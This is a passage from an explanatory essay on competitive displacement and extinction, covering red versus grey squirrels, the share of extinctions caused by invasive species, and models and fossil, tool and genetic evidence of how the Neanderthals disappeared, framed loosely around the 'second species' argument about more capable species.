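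The pine marten, a squirrel-eating relative of the weasel, has recently reversed some of the red squirrels' losses. Gamekeepers had killed off martens over most of Britain and Ireland by the early twentieth century. As martens recovered in the Irish midlands and parts of Scotland, grey squirrel numbers fell and red squirrels returned. Greys are heavier than reds, spend more time on the ground, and seem slow to react to the scent of martens, which reds have lived with for thousands of years. This resembles Chesson's example of a predator that reduces the dominant species' advantage.

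Red squirrels also survive where grey squirrels do badly or cannot go. Spruce plantations such as Kielder Forest in Northumberland suit reds better because they have small seeds and few acorns. The sea keeps greys off the Isle of Wight. Greys can reach Anglesey, a Welsh island, by bridge, but conservationists trapped them there for about fifteen years until none were left, and the reds recovered from a few dozen to several hundred. The reds' survival on Anglesey depends on people who want to protect them and are able to control the greys.

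After a century and a half of competition, the red squirrel, the weaker competitor, has lost most of its British range but still lives in part of it. Even if it disappeared from Britain, the species would survive, because it lives in forests from Ireland to the Pacific coast of Asia.

### How often introduced competitors cause extinction

Blackburn (2019) used the 2017 Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of threatened and extinct species, to ask whether alien species are more likely than native ones to cause extinctions. Alien species had contributed to 300 of 953 extinctions and were the only listed cause of 126, or 13% of the total. Artensterben's *Threatened by invasive species* reports another count, in which invaders had a part in 338 of 981 extinctions but were the main cause of only 84. In both counts, invaders had some part in about a third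 of extinctions. The counts differ more on how many extinctions invaders caused by themselves, which is harder to judge when a forest was shrinking while rats were spreading through it.

The share is similar for living species. IUCN (2023) reports that invasive species affect 25.5% of the threatened species in groups it has completely assessed. In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, Gurevitch and Padilla (2004) doubted that invaders were generally to blame for extinctions and called for a more critical look at the evidence. Habitat loss threatened more than five times as many species as invaders did.

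All these totals put competitors together with predators and diseases. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines tried to separate them, as Zimmer (2008) reported in the *New York Times*. They found that introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of the documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species. Competition can therefore account for at most one-fifth, and probably much less, since the remainder also includes diseases. Sax and Gaines saw little sign that competition had caused any. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, had already concluded from theory and data that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss or interactions such as predation. The evidence from plants is similar. New Zealand has gained some two thousand wild-growing foreign plants, about as many as it had native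 ones, and has lost only a handful of the natives.

Sax gave Zimmer a reason why predators are worse than competitors: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." To eliminate a rival, a competitor has to be better everywhere the rival lives, or the rival will survive in the places where it isn't.

A decline in the weaker species also affects competition and predation differently. As a weaker competitor becomes rare, its members compete less with one another, and the survivors may find enough food in what the stronger species leaves. Rarity gives no such relief from a predator that has other prey. *Didinium* starved after eating all of its only prey, but cats on an island can live on rabbits while they kill the last few birds. A disease with a second host can persist in the same way. Squirrelpox does not die out when red squirrels become scarce, because grey squirrels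 still carry it.

Competition is also slow, which weakens the case for calling it harmless. The slow breeder in the earlier worked example took about 920 years to disappear, but most introductions are less than 500 years old, and many are less than 200. A native tree that lives for centuries may already be unable to replace itself among foreign seedlings, yet botanists would still list it as present. Ecologists call such delayed losses extinction debt. Nobody knows how many of New Zealand's native plants can no longer replace themselves, so the eventual number of extinctions could be higher than the low count so far.

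The record of predators has the opposite bias. Many of the extinctions blamed on them happened on islands, where birds and snails had evolved without rats or cats and had nowhere to retreat. The native fish of Lake Victoria were similarly isolated when people introduced the Nile perch in 1954 and it began eating them. On a continent, prey have usually met similar hunters before, and animals from one valley can repopulate the next if the population there is wiped out. Island losses are therefore a poor guide to the effects of an average introduction. All these reviews also start from species that are extinct or in danger, so they leave out introduced species that died out or settled without noticeable harm, which people seldom record.

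### Did the more intelligent species win?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema*, reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. They accept that humans have done so but say they know of no nonhuman example.

More capable species other than humans have caused some extinctions, at least if animals that people transported count as nonhuman causes. By the 1890s, Lyall's wren, a tiny flightless bird, survived only on Stephens Island in New Zealand. Cats arrived with the lighthouse keepers and killed off the wren within a few years. The intelligence of a cat and a bird is hard to compare, but rats helped to wipe out several of Hawaii's tree snail species, and few people would rank a snail above a rat.

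Cases without any human help are much harder to establish, because fossils rarely show why a species vanished. Later finds suggested that most of South America's native marsupial-like predators had already died out before northern carnivores arrived in any numbers. Palaeontologists had previously thought that the brainier northerners outcompeted them after the two continents joined about three million years ago. The claim in *Noema* may well be right if it covers only extinctions without human help, but the lack of a known example is weak support for it when the evidence is this poor.

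Richards and colleagues have stronger support for their claim that superior intelligence is not the key determinant. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Plants changed the atmosphere and may have contributed to a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. More recent cases also support the claim. The brown tree snake reached Guam as a stowaway in cargo in about the 1940s. Inverse's *Invasive "Alien" Species Are the Primary Cause of Recent Global Extinctions* blames it for the loss of more than half of the island's native bird and lizard species and two of its three bats. Some of those animals survive elsewhere, but the Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else and is extinct. A skin fungus, which has no brain, has probably driven dozens of frog species extinct.

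These examples show that a species can eliminate another without being more intelligent, but they don't show whether intelligence helps. Ecologists who compared several hundred introductions of birds found that species with large brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves, and later studies of mammals found the same. A flexible animal can presumably find new foods and learn to recognize new dangers. But a species only has to survive and breed to establish itself, and many large-brained species have done that without eliminating any others.

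When researchers gave wild squirrels a difficult puzzle with food inside, more of the grey squirrels than of the reds solved it, although the successful reds were quicker. But the greys got most of their advantage over the reds from their ability to digest acorns and resist squirrelpox, and neither has an obvious connection to solving puzzles.

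## Models of the Neanderthals' disappearance

Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, spread into Europe about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals, who had lived there for at least 300,000 years, had disappeared about 5,000 years later. Neanderthals made tools, hunted large animals and had brains about as big as ours, so their disappearance parallels the second species argument more closely than the retreat of a squirrel does.

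Researchers cannot rerun the encounter between Neanderthals and modern humans, so they simulate it. A modeller chooses assumptions, such as how many people lived in Europe and how fast they bred, and simulates both populations over thousands of years. If the Neanderthals vanish at about the right time, those assumptions are enough to produce a disappearance. Other assumptions may be enough too, and researchers have few facts to help them choose between the alternatives: roughly when the Neanderthals vanished, how long the two species overlapped, and how much Neanderthal DNA people carry today.

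A model's assumptions can also determine its result. In the late 1990s, Flores's *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* assumed that both species shared one niche and that modern humans survived better. Neanderthal extinction then seemed "unavoidable", as expected from the competitive exclusion principle.

### Competition for land and food

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, asked whether climate or competition had shrunk the Neanderthals' range. They sorted dated archaeological sites into three periods: a mostly mild one from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a very cold one until 38,600, and another mild one until 36,500. They then used a computer program to compare the sites with simulated temperature and rainfall, identify the conditions each species had lived in, and map where else in Europe those conditions existed.

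In the last period studied, Neanderthal sites lay only in Mediterranean regions. Yet the conditions they had lived in during the earlier cold period now covered a larger area than they occupied, so climate had not confined them there. Modern humans were meanwhile spreading into a wider range of conditions, including those of the last Neanderthal refuge. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition with modern humans had displaced the Neanderthals.

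The evidence for the last period consists of five Neanderthal sites. The map projected from the cold period covered three or four of them, depending on how strictly it is read, and chance alone would produce a match this good 6% to 14% of the time. That misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, although Banks and colleagues describe the prediction as better than chance. They also inferred competition by ruling out climate, and did not simulate competition itself. The maps would look much the same if modern humans had moved into land that Neanderthals had already lost for some other reason.

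Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, simulated competition using the Lotka-Volterra equations. They let each species' carrying capacity depend on its culture, meaning its stock of tools and techniques. Larger populations produce more innovations, and better techniques support larger populations, so a population can settle in either of two states, small with simple techniques or large with advanced ones. In the model, a small group with a more advanced culture can displace a larger group with a simpler one, even if both species are equally intelligent.

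*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals by modern humans* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) extends the model across a map and counts skilled people instead of measuring culture. In one example, a region supports a population of 20 if it has fewer than 11 skilled people, and 50 if it has more. Half of any population ends up skilled, so a population of 20 has 10 skilled members and stays at 20, while a population of 50 has 25 and stays at 50. The two species learn, breed and migrate equally well, and each harms the other only half as much as it harms itself. The only difference is that modern humans start in Africa at 50 and Neanderthals start in Eurasia at 20.

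Modern humans then arrive in two waves. The first is sparse, and each species settles at about 13. A second, dense wave follows from Africa. Its 50 modern humans crowd the few remaining Neanderthals as much as 25 Neanderthals would, but the land can support only 20, so the Neanderthals die out. If each species harms the other only a tenth as much as itself, 50 modern humans crowd the Neanderthals only as much as 5 Neanderthals would, and about 15 Neanderthals survive beside 48 modern humans. Wakano and colleagues call this outcome assimilation, because they expect interbreeding to absorb such a minority.

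Replacement also requires that the advanced state be fairly easy to reach. Under Wakano and colleagues' approximate formula, the second wave would retreat if a population needed more than about 30 people, instead of 22, to keep its skills. Both species would then persist at low numbers, even in Africa.

The model's weak point is its assumption that, by historical accident, every modern population started in the large state and every Neanderthal population in the small one. Wakano and colleagues admit that this "may be special pleading", but they show that replacement still follows if only some of the modern populations start large. The model also leaves out interbreeding, borrowed techniques, mountains and climate.

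Timmermann's *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) reintroduced climate, simulating the two species as they spread, competed and interbred through the abrupt warmings and coolings of the last ice age. These swings mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction overall. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared realistically only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. This agrees with Gilpin and colleagues, since techniques that let the same land feed more people are a way to exploit food better.

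A press release that Popular Archaeology reprinted as *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* went further, claiming that only competition can explain the rapid extinction. The simulations support that claim only for the scenarios they included. The advantage in finding food was also a setting in the model. Timmermann found how large it had to be to match the record, rather than measuring it from the remains of Neanderthal meals.

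### Random drift and repeated migration

Feldman also helped build a model in which modern humans have no advantage in survival or reproduction. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) describe it in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*. In the model, Europe holds a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and an offshoot of another random band takes its territory. Occasionally a band arrives from Africa and has the same chance as any other of taking the vacant territory. The "drift" in the title is change in each species' share of the bands through luck alone.

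As long as migration is only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals eventually disappear in every run of the model, whatever the sizes of the two populations. This is because more modern humans will arrive if those in Europe die out, but there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to replace the ones in Europe.

Suppose Europe holds 100 bands, all equally likely to leave descendants. If a single modern band gains a territory, its descendants have a 1% chance of one day holding every territory. If 100 such bands arrive, each after the previous one's descendants have died out, the Neanderthals have a 37% chance of outlasting them all. With 500 such bands, the chance is below 1%.

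Kolodny and Feldman tested whether drift could have replaced the Neanderthals within an overlap of 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject drift only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years, or 24 times during the overlap. But the 12,000-year figure includes the overlap in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, as some estimates for Europe suggest, the same 24 changes would require a territory to change hands about every 210 years. The test is also lenient because it rejects drift only if the real replacement was faster than 95% of the simulated ones, so passing it shows only that drift is a possible explanation.

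Kolodny and Feldman argue that modern humans' seemingly steady advance is compatible with drift, even though drift would be expected to move back and forth. Many of their simulated takeovers also look steady, particularly near the end. Archaeologists can see only one history, which ended in a takeover, and histories with that ending tend to move towards it.

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, either species can replace the other if migration runs both ways, but modern humans are much more likely to do so because their African population is larger. More migrants leave Africa than enter it, and a Neanderthal band that reaches Africa has more rivals to outlast. The model depends heavily on this imbalance in migration. It also treats the species as unable to interbreed, although Kolodny and Feldman knew that they had.

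### Small populations

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) asked whether Neanderthals were so few that they could have died out by themselves. Their models leave out modern humans. Using software that conservationists apply to endangered animals, they gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 for 10,000 years, running each setting ten times.

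Inbreeding alone was not enough. At the levels of harmful inherited mutations that geneticists estimate for modern humans, only populations of 50 were at risk. Difficulty in finding mates had a much larger effect. Biologists call this an Allee effect, a fall in growth when a population becomes sparse. The share of women who give birth in a year is

*E* = *p*₀ × *N*/(*N* + *A*),

where *N* is the size of the population, *p*₀ is the share when mates are plentiful, and *A* is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set *p*₀ at 0.33, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, some runs ended in extinction when *A* reached 200, and all ten did when it reached 301. These values lengthen the interval between births to 3.6 and 4 years. Intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the change required is small.

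Without the Allee effect, the simulated population grew by only about 0.8% a year, so a modest drop in births was enough to turn growth into decline.

Nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals or any other humans. Four years between births is ordinary among hunter-gatherers who have not died out, so that interval need not lead to extinction. Presumably more of their children survive than in the model. The models also do not explain the timing. Genetic estimates suggest that Neanderthals had been few in number for several hundred thousand years, yet they vanished only after modern humans came. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have settled between Neanderthal groups and isolated them from one another. Modern humans could then have caused the extinction without competing for food or attacking anyone.

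### Absorption

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by having children with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models small Neanderthal groups that repeatedly took in a few modern humans. Although neither species' genes gave any advantage in the model, the modern humans' genes almost completely replaced the Neanderthals' within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

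A small, steady flow of newcomers is enough to replace almost all Neanderthal ancestry. If newcomers make up 1% of the parents in each 25-year generation, Neanderthal ancestry shrinks by 1% per generation. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, about 1.8% of it (0.99⁴⁰⁰) is left.

Genetic dilution works only if modern humans with no Neanderthal ancestry keep arriving. Amadei and colleagues assume an infinite population of them, which they think reasonable because modern humans far outnumbered Neanderthals. Even their shortest estimate of the time needed is longer than the two groups overlapped in most of Europe, so the dilution would have had to begin earlier, further east. They point to genetic signs of much older interbreeding, although the modern humans involved left no surviving lineages.

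Wakano and colleagues describe other, earlier simulations in which advancing modern humans picked up far more Neanderthal DNA than people carry today, even when the two species seldom interbred. The earlier researchers concluded that something must have kept the species mostly apart.

Absorption is a different kind of loss from the others. In Amadei's model, the Neanderthals cease to exist as a separate population, but a Neanderthal can live a full life and leave grandchildren, and no generation need suffer unusual deaths. Michael Barton, an archaeologist who worked on an earlier model of mixing, told ASU News in *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* that Neanderthals' successful adaptations to harsh conditions had made them vulnerable to this kind of extinction but had also ensured that some of their genes survived.

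### Differences between regions

Models of the Neanderthals' disappearance are hard to test against a single end date. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) divides Europe into 16 regions and estimates for each one how much plant matter grew, how many grazing and browsing animals it could feed, and when the characteristic tools of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* appeared or disappeared.

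The two species overlapped for longer where the land could support more small and medium-sized herbivores (up to 300 kilograms). On the lower Danube, one of the most productive regions, they overlapped for at least 4,800 years. In four regions, including Britain and the Carpathians, the last Neanderthal tools are older than the first modern human tools. Plant growth there was on average 27% lower than in the regions with an overlap, and it varied more.

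Modern humans had not yet reached these four regions when the Neanderthals there disappeared, so they cannot have eaten the local Neanderthals' food. They might still have done harm from a distance by cutting off the neighbours with whom those Neanderthals exchanged mates, but poor and unreliable hunting is a simpler explanation. The basic competition equations also do not predict that Neanderthals would disappear earlier where herbivores were scarcer. If the land feeds twice as many of both species, both carrying capacities double and the same species wins. However, small populations are more likely to die out in a run of bad years, so a poor region could have lost its Neanderthals early even if competition there was no fiercer.

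The dates have wide margins of error, and Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues had to assume which species made which tools. For example, the gap in Britain is about 1,000 years under one rule for selecting dates and 7,000 under a stricter one.

Other work also suggests that climate did the most harm to populations that were already weak. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a recent simulation of Spain and Portugal, found that severe cold spells greatly reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only if the population was already fragile. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that Neanderthal numbers fell in that earlier period even though the area suitable for them stayed stable or grew.

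### Small numbers and competition together

Kolodny and Feldman presented drift as a "null hypothesis", a default that researchers should prefer until evidence rules it out, and Vaesen and colleagues claimed the same status for small population size. The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin (2022) reject this in *Not by demography alone*. They argue that a null hypothesis in an experiment is that the result could be noise, whereas drift is a rival account of what happened and needs evidence just as competition does. They add that drift is no simpler, since an explanation by competition alone also has only one cause.

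They mainly argue that small population size is compatible with climate or rivalry as an explanation, because something has to make a population small and keep it small. They give the Black Death as a comparison. It spread quickly because Europeans lived close together, but they were crowded because they lived in towns, so it would be a mistake to count crowding and the growth of towns as separate causes. Similarly, Neanderthals may have been few because the climate kept reducing their numbers, or because their way of life supported fewer people. The steady migration in Kolodny and Feldman's model also depends on Africa's ability to support more bands.

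Small numbers alone do not necessarily drive a species extinct. Mountain gorillas have declined for 100,000 years and carry many harmful mutations, yet they have survived for thousands of generations at very low numbers. Conservationists worry about them now because people have recently taken their habitat and poached them. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups for a very long time, and Currie and Meneganzin suggest that the Neanderthals' way of life may have been good enough for them to survive until they had competitors.

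The figures from Vaesen and colleagues show how two causes can combine. In their simulations of a population of 1,000 with a birth every three years, the first populations died out when that interval was lengthened to 3.6 years, and all of them did at 4 years. If scarce mates alone would lengthen the interval to 3.5 years, and the loss of good hunting grounds to modern humans alone would do the same, the population would survive either one. Both together would lengthen it to 4 years and the population would die out, so it would make no sense to single out one of them as the real cause.

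Currie and Meneganzin accept that pure bad luck would be a separate explanation. Their argument also leaves open whether modern humans were superior. If Africa supported more people because it was warmer and larger, its migrants could have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. But the argument is a reason not to conclude that there was no competition just because a model without it can reproduce the Neanderthals' disappearance.

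### Superiority and violence in the models

None of these models includes hatred, yet in most of them the Neanderthals can disappear. This supports the claim that displacement does not require malice, but several of the models undermine the claim that the species that displaces another is the more capable one. Modern humans win through culture in Gilpin's model and through better use of food in Timmermann's, but in Kolodny and Feldman's they only need to keep arriving, and in Vaesen's the Neanderthals can disappear without them. A larger population might count as a form of capability, but with one-way migration the Neanderthals disappear even if the African population is smaller than theirs.

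Bostrom used the Neanderthals as an example of a species that failed to stop a more capable one. If drift or absorption explains most of their disappearance, they are a poor example, because the two species may have been equally capable. The models cannot show which explanation is right, because each reproduces roughly the same event and researchers know least about the settings that would distinguish them, such as the rate of migration or the difficulty of finding a mate.

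The models also cannot show that the Neanderthals died peacefully. Feldman told Stanford News that he presumed there was "a lot of violence going on at that time" (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016), but the model he was describing has no separate term for violence. As in the basic equations, a competition coefficient could reflect shared prey or murdered hunters. A band that dies out in Kolodny and Feldman's simulation might have starved, or its neighbours might have killed everyone in it. The simulation would replace the band in the same way and produce the same curve in both cases.

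## Bones, tools and ancient DNA: how other human species ended

Simulations can show how the Neanderthals might have disappeared, while excavated remains show some of what happened, including where each human species lived, who suffered wounds and who had children with whom. We can learn little about motive from these remains, because a killing leaves the same mark on bone whatever the reason.

### Contact before the final replacement

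Neanderthals did not always lose ground to modern humans. They lived in the Levant until roughly 100,000 years ago, when modern humans from Africa seem to have replaced them. About 80,000 years ago Neanderthals replaced modern humans in turn, and they held the region until about 55,000 years ago. This sequence depends on a modest number of fossils, many with uncertain dates, and no site in the region shows the two species meeting.

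Nobody knows whether the Neanderthals pushed the modern humans out. A short, severe change in climate may have killed off the modern humans, who were a small population at the edge of their range, and Neanderthals may then have moved into empty land. The cause of the later reversal is just as uncertain. Some archaeologists think that climate drove the Neanderthals away, but the bones of rodents that owls carried into caves show no marked change in the environment between 70,000 and 55,000 years ago. The chemistry of goat and gazelle teeth from Amud Cave in Israel also points to a stable climate.

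The events of 80,000 years ago would be hard to explain if modern humans had always been more capable than Neanderthals and the more capable species kept the land. Modern humans may have gained their advantage later, through new tools or greater numbers. Which species competed better may also have depended on the climate, as it did with Park's beetles. Or the two species may not have competed at all.

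Modern humans also failed to stay in Europe when they first arrived. Teeth and tools place them in Mandrin Cave, in the Rhône Valley, between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago, but Neanderthals later reoccupied it. Lasting settlement came afterwards, and modern humans had reached north-western Europe by about 47,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026), a study of DNA from 27 of the last Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Neanderthals disappeared from that region between 44,200 and 40,600 years ago.

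Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for several thousand years, but they may not have met in every region. Radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that modern humans reached Belgium only after the Neanderthals there had gone. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, by contrast, a single layer contained a Neanderthal bone and one that researchers attribute to a modern human. A layer can build up over centuries, so these two people may not have lived at the same time.

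### Wounds and cut marks

The best-known candidate for a Neanderthal killed by a modern human is Shanidar 3, a man who died more than 50,000 years ago in what is now Iraqi Kurdistan. He had a deep cut in one rib. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* describes experiments from which the anthropologist Steven Churchill and his colleagues concluded that a light projectile had made the wound. They raised the possibility that a modern human threw it. But many researchers think Shanidar 3 lived before modern humans returned to the region. Churchill had also found separately that the bones of Neanderthals and early modern humans show the same signs of throwing, so a thrown weapon does not identify the thrower's species.

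A second skeleton from the same cave makes a Neanderthal attacker more plausible. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes Shanidar A, an adult who lived 70,000 to 75,000 years ago. The left shoulder blade has an almost perfectly round hole about 15 millimetres across, with cracks radiating from it. A front tooth had also split lengthwise years earlier, from a fall or a blow, and tartar had grown over the break. Neanderthals held the region at the time, so if someone killed Shanidar A, the killer was probably a Neanderthal too. The body lay close to several others that Neanderthals had placed in the same small space on separate occasions.

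A young adult Neanderthal from St Césaire in south-western France survived a blow to the head. *Evidence for interpersonal violence in the St. Césaire Neanderthal* (Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues, 2002) describes a healed fracture in the skull vault, found by reconstructing the skull with computed tomography. The skeleton came from a level then dated to about 36,000 years ago, though later radiocarbon work puts it nearer 41,000. Modern humans had reached Europe by then, but the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that there was no evidence of them in the area and that Zollikofer thought a fight between species unlikely.

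Scientific American's *Conflict and Care among the Neandertals* reports that Zollikofer and his colleagues thought the attacker most likely came from the victim's own group, because members of a social species interact mostly within their groups. That pattern is weak evidence about who struck a particular blow, since people meet strangers less often than companions but may be more likely to attack them when they do. The healed bone is better evidence of care, because the injured person probably needed help to recover.

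Human violence is much older than any meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* describes a skull about 430,000 years old from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, with two fractures probably made by the same object. Either blow could have killed, and the repetition suggests, according to the study, that the attacker meant to kill. This is evidence of intent but not of malice, because someone can strike twice to win a quarrel over food. Violence also continued after the Neanderthals had gone. *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence* (Kranioti, Grigorescu and Harvati, 2019) examines the skull of a modern human who died in Romania about 33,000 years ago, when only another modern human could have been the attacker.

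Cut marks show what someone did to a body but not how the person died. The Neanderthal remains from Goyet in Belgium, most of which date from 45,000 to 41,000 years ago, are in small pieces with damage that suggests cannibalism. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the people whose DNA they could read were women or adolescent girls and young boys, none of them close relatives. Sulphur in their bones suggests that they came from elsewhere, so another group may have captured or killed them, but neither the DNA nor the cuts identify the butchers. Neanderthals had butchered other Neanderthals in southern France tens of thousands of years earlier, so the butchers at Goyet need not have been modern humans.

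The most direct sign that modern humans may have butchered a Neanderthal comes from Les Rois, also in France. A child's jaw with some Neanderthal features was found among tools of a kind modern humans made, and it had cut marks like those on reindeer bones from the site. Researchers disagree about whether the child was a Neanderthal.

*Earliest Cranio-Encephalic Trauma from the Levantine Middle Palaeolithic* notes that researchers have seldom documented serious skull injuries from this period, and that some of those may have been accidental. One earlier study attributed a healed Neanderthal skull injury from Krapina, in Croatia, to the hazards of living in caves.

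But even frequent killing could leave few traces. Suppose archaeologists had 40 partial skeletons from the period of overlap, and modern humans had killed one Neanderthal in ten. If half of those killings marked bone, and a quarter of the marked bones survived, the expected number of visible victims would be 40 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.5. If modern humans had killed half of all Neanderthals, it would be 2.5. These figures are illustrative, but they show why finding few visible victims cannot rule out regular killing.

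Violence is much easier to detect where many fairly complete skeletons survive. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues, 2021) reports more than a hundred previously unrecorded healed and unhealed injuries among 61 people buried at Jebel Sahaba, a Nile Valley cemetery from the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have no Neanderthal cemetery of that size.

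### Old ideas of progress and what specialists now think

The story that a superior people violently replaced an inferior one is older than nearly all of this evidence. The geologist William King named *Homo neanderthalensis* in 1864 and ranked the species well below modern humans. Half a century later, the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described Neanderthals as brutish and ape-like, partly because he misread the skeleton of an old man with severe arthritis. European writers of the period often treated the disappearance of "inferior" peoples as a law of nature. That belief excused colonial conquest, and it also gave them a reason to find violent replacement convincing before they had physical evidence of it.

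The archaeologist João Zilhão thinks that Victorian ideas of "evolution-as-progress and ancient-as-primitive" still influence his field. Other researchers have made the opposite accusation, that egalitarian politics leads people to deny real differences between human species. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, tested both claims by surveying 216 specialists. They compared respondents' support for social hierarchy, belief in human superiority over animals, and agreeableness with their views on the Neanderthals. Of 33 correlations with individual causes of extinction, two were significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, fewer than a third of the specialists invited by email responded, and those with strong political views may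 have declined to answer.

Respondents rated demographic causes, such as small population size, at an average of 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, environmental causes at 3.08 and competition with modern humans at 2.40. They disagreed more about competition and the environment than about demography. Population size scored 4.44, the highest of any single cause.

The low score for competition depends partly on how the survey grouped its questions. Specialists rated the social advantages of modern humans at 3.19, almost level with climate at 3.20, but lower ratings for cognitive advantages (2.19) and physical ones (1.51) reduced the average. If Currie and Meneganzin are right, demography is not a true alternative to the other causes, because something had to make the population small. The survey did not list violence as a cause, so it does not show how many specialists think violence mattered.

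### Interbreeding, almost all in one direction

People whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherit about 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues point out that all 13 available modern human genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal ancestry. Four of those people, from Romania and Bulgaria, had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

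Geneticists now have DNA from the cell nucleus of 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows such recent mixing with modern humans. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested ten Neanderthals by measuring candidate stretches of modern human DNA. Recombination cuts inherited stretches into shorter pieces each generation, so after *g* generations they average about 100/*g* centimorgans, a unit of distance along a chromosome. A modern human ancestor ten generations back would leave pieces averaging 10 centimorgans. After 500 generations, the longest plausible gap in this case, the average would be only 0.2, but a mixed genome could still have several pieces longer than 1. The longest candidate they found was 0.41. These stretches probably came from much older mixing or from ancestors that the two species shared.

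This result is hard to reconcile with the dilution model of Amadei and colleagues, at least in north-western Europe. If modern humans had made up 1% of the parents in each generation for 2,500 years, about 63% of the last Neanderthals' ancestry would have been modern human. The Neanderthals in Belgium and France had no detectable modern human ancestry. Dilution could still have happened elsewhere, since most of the Neanderthals with usable DNA come from a few places.

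The imbalance has several possible explanations. The children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, or those who lived among Neanderthals may have had fewer children. Geography may also explain it. Modern humans mixed with Neanderthals early in their expansion and then carried the resulting DNA across Eurasia. Neanderthals were already widespread, so any mixing would have affected only the groups near the newcomers. None of these explanations shows whether the encounters were friendly, because the DNA would look much the same whether couples formed willingly or men captured women.

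### Inbreeding and the last decline

Specialists in the survey rated inbreeding at 3.12, the fourth-highest score of eleven named causes. Some of the best evidence came from El Sidrón Cave in northern Spain, where 13 related Neanderthals lived about 49,000 years ago. In *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019) found 17 abnormalities that were probably present from birth among 1,674 identified bones and teeth. Four of the 13 individuals had a cleft in the first neck vertebra. Between about 0.1% and 4% of people have one today, depending on the type, usually without symptoms. Ríos and colleagues suggested that this family might represent the beginning of the Neanderthals' collapse.

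Inbreeding in one Neanderthal family cannot show how the whole species was faring. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues read the genome of a Neanderthal from Goyet in detail and did not find the excess of long identical stretches of DNA that appears when close relatives have children together. Earlier Neanderthals from the Altai mountains of Siberia did have this excess, so the western groups seem to have been larger or better connected.

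Inbreeding could also have harmed Neanderthals gradually, through a build-up of harmful mutations. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of such mutations and found no significant increase in any. Two of the comparisons gave *p*-values just under 0.1, and there are few good genomes, so they could have missed a modest change. But genetic diversity did not fall either. Neanderthals had long carried more harmful mutations than modern humans, which may have left them vulnerable, but this burden stayed roughly the same for tens of thousands of years, so it does not explain why they died out when they did.

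The genetic evidence fits a sudden Neanderthal decline better than a slow one. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) added ten new sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, to 49 earlier ones. They estimate that the Neanderthals' effective population size began to fall sharply about 44,500 years ago and was lowest about 42,000 years ago. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate, and is usually smaller than the true number of individuals. The estimate has a wide margin of error because it relies on a single piece of DNA.

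Such a crash is compatible with the stable diversity that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found. An idealised population of effective size *N* keeps a fraction (1 − 1/(2*N*)) of its diversity in each generation. If the effective size had fallen to 500, the Neanderthals would still have had about 90% of their diversity after 100 generations, so they could have disappeared before inbreeding became detectable.

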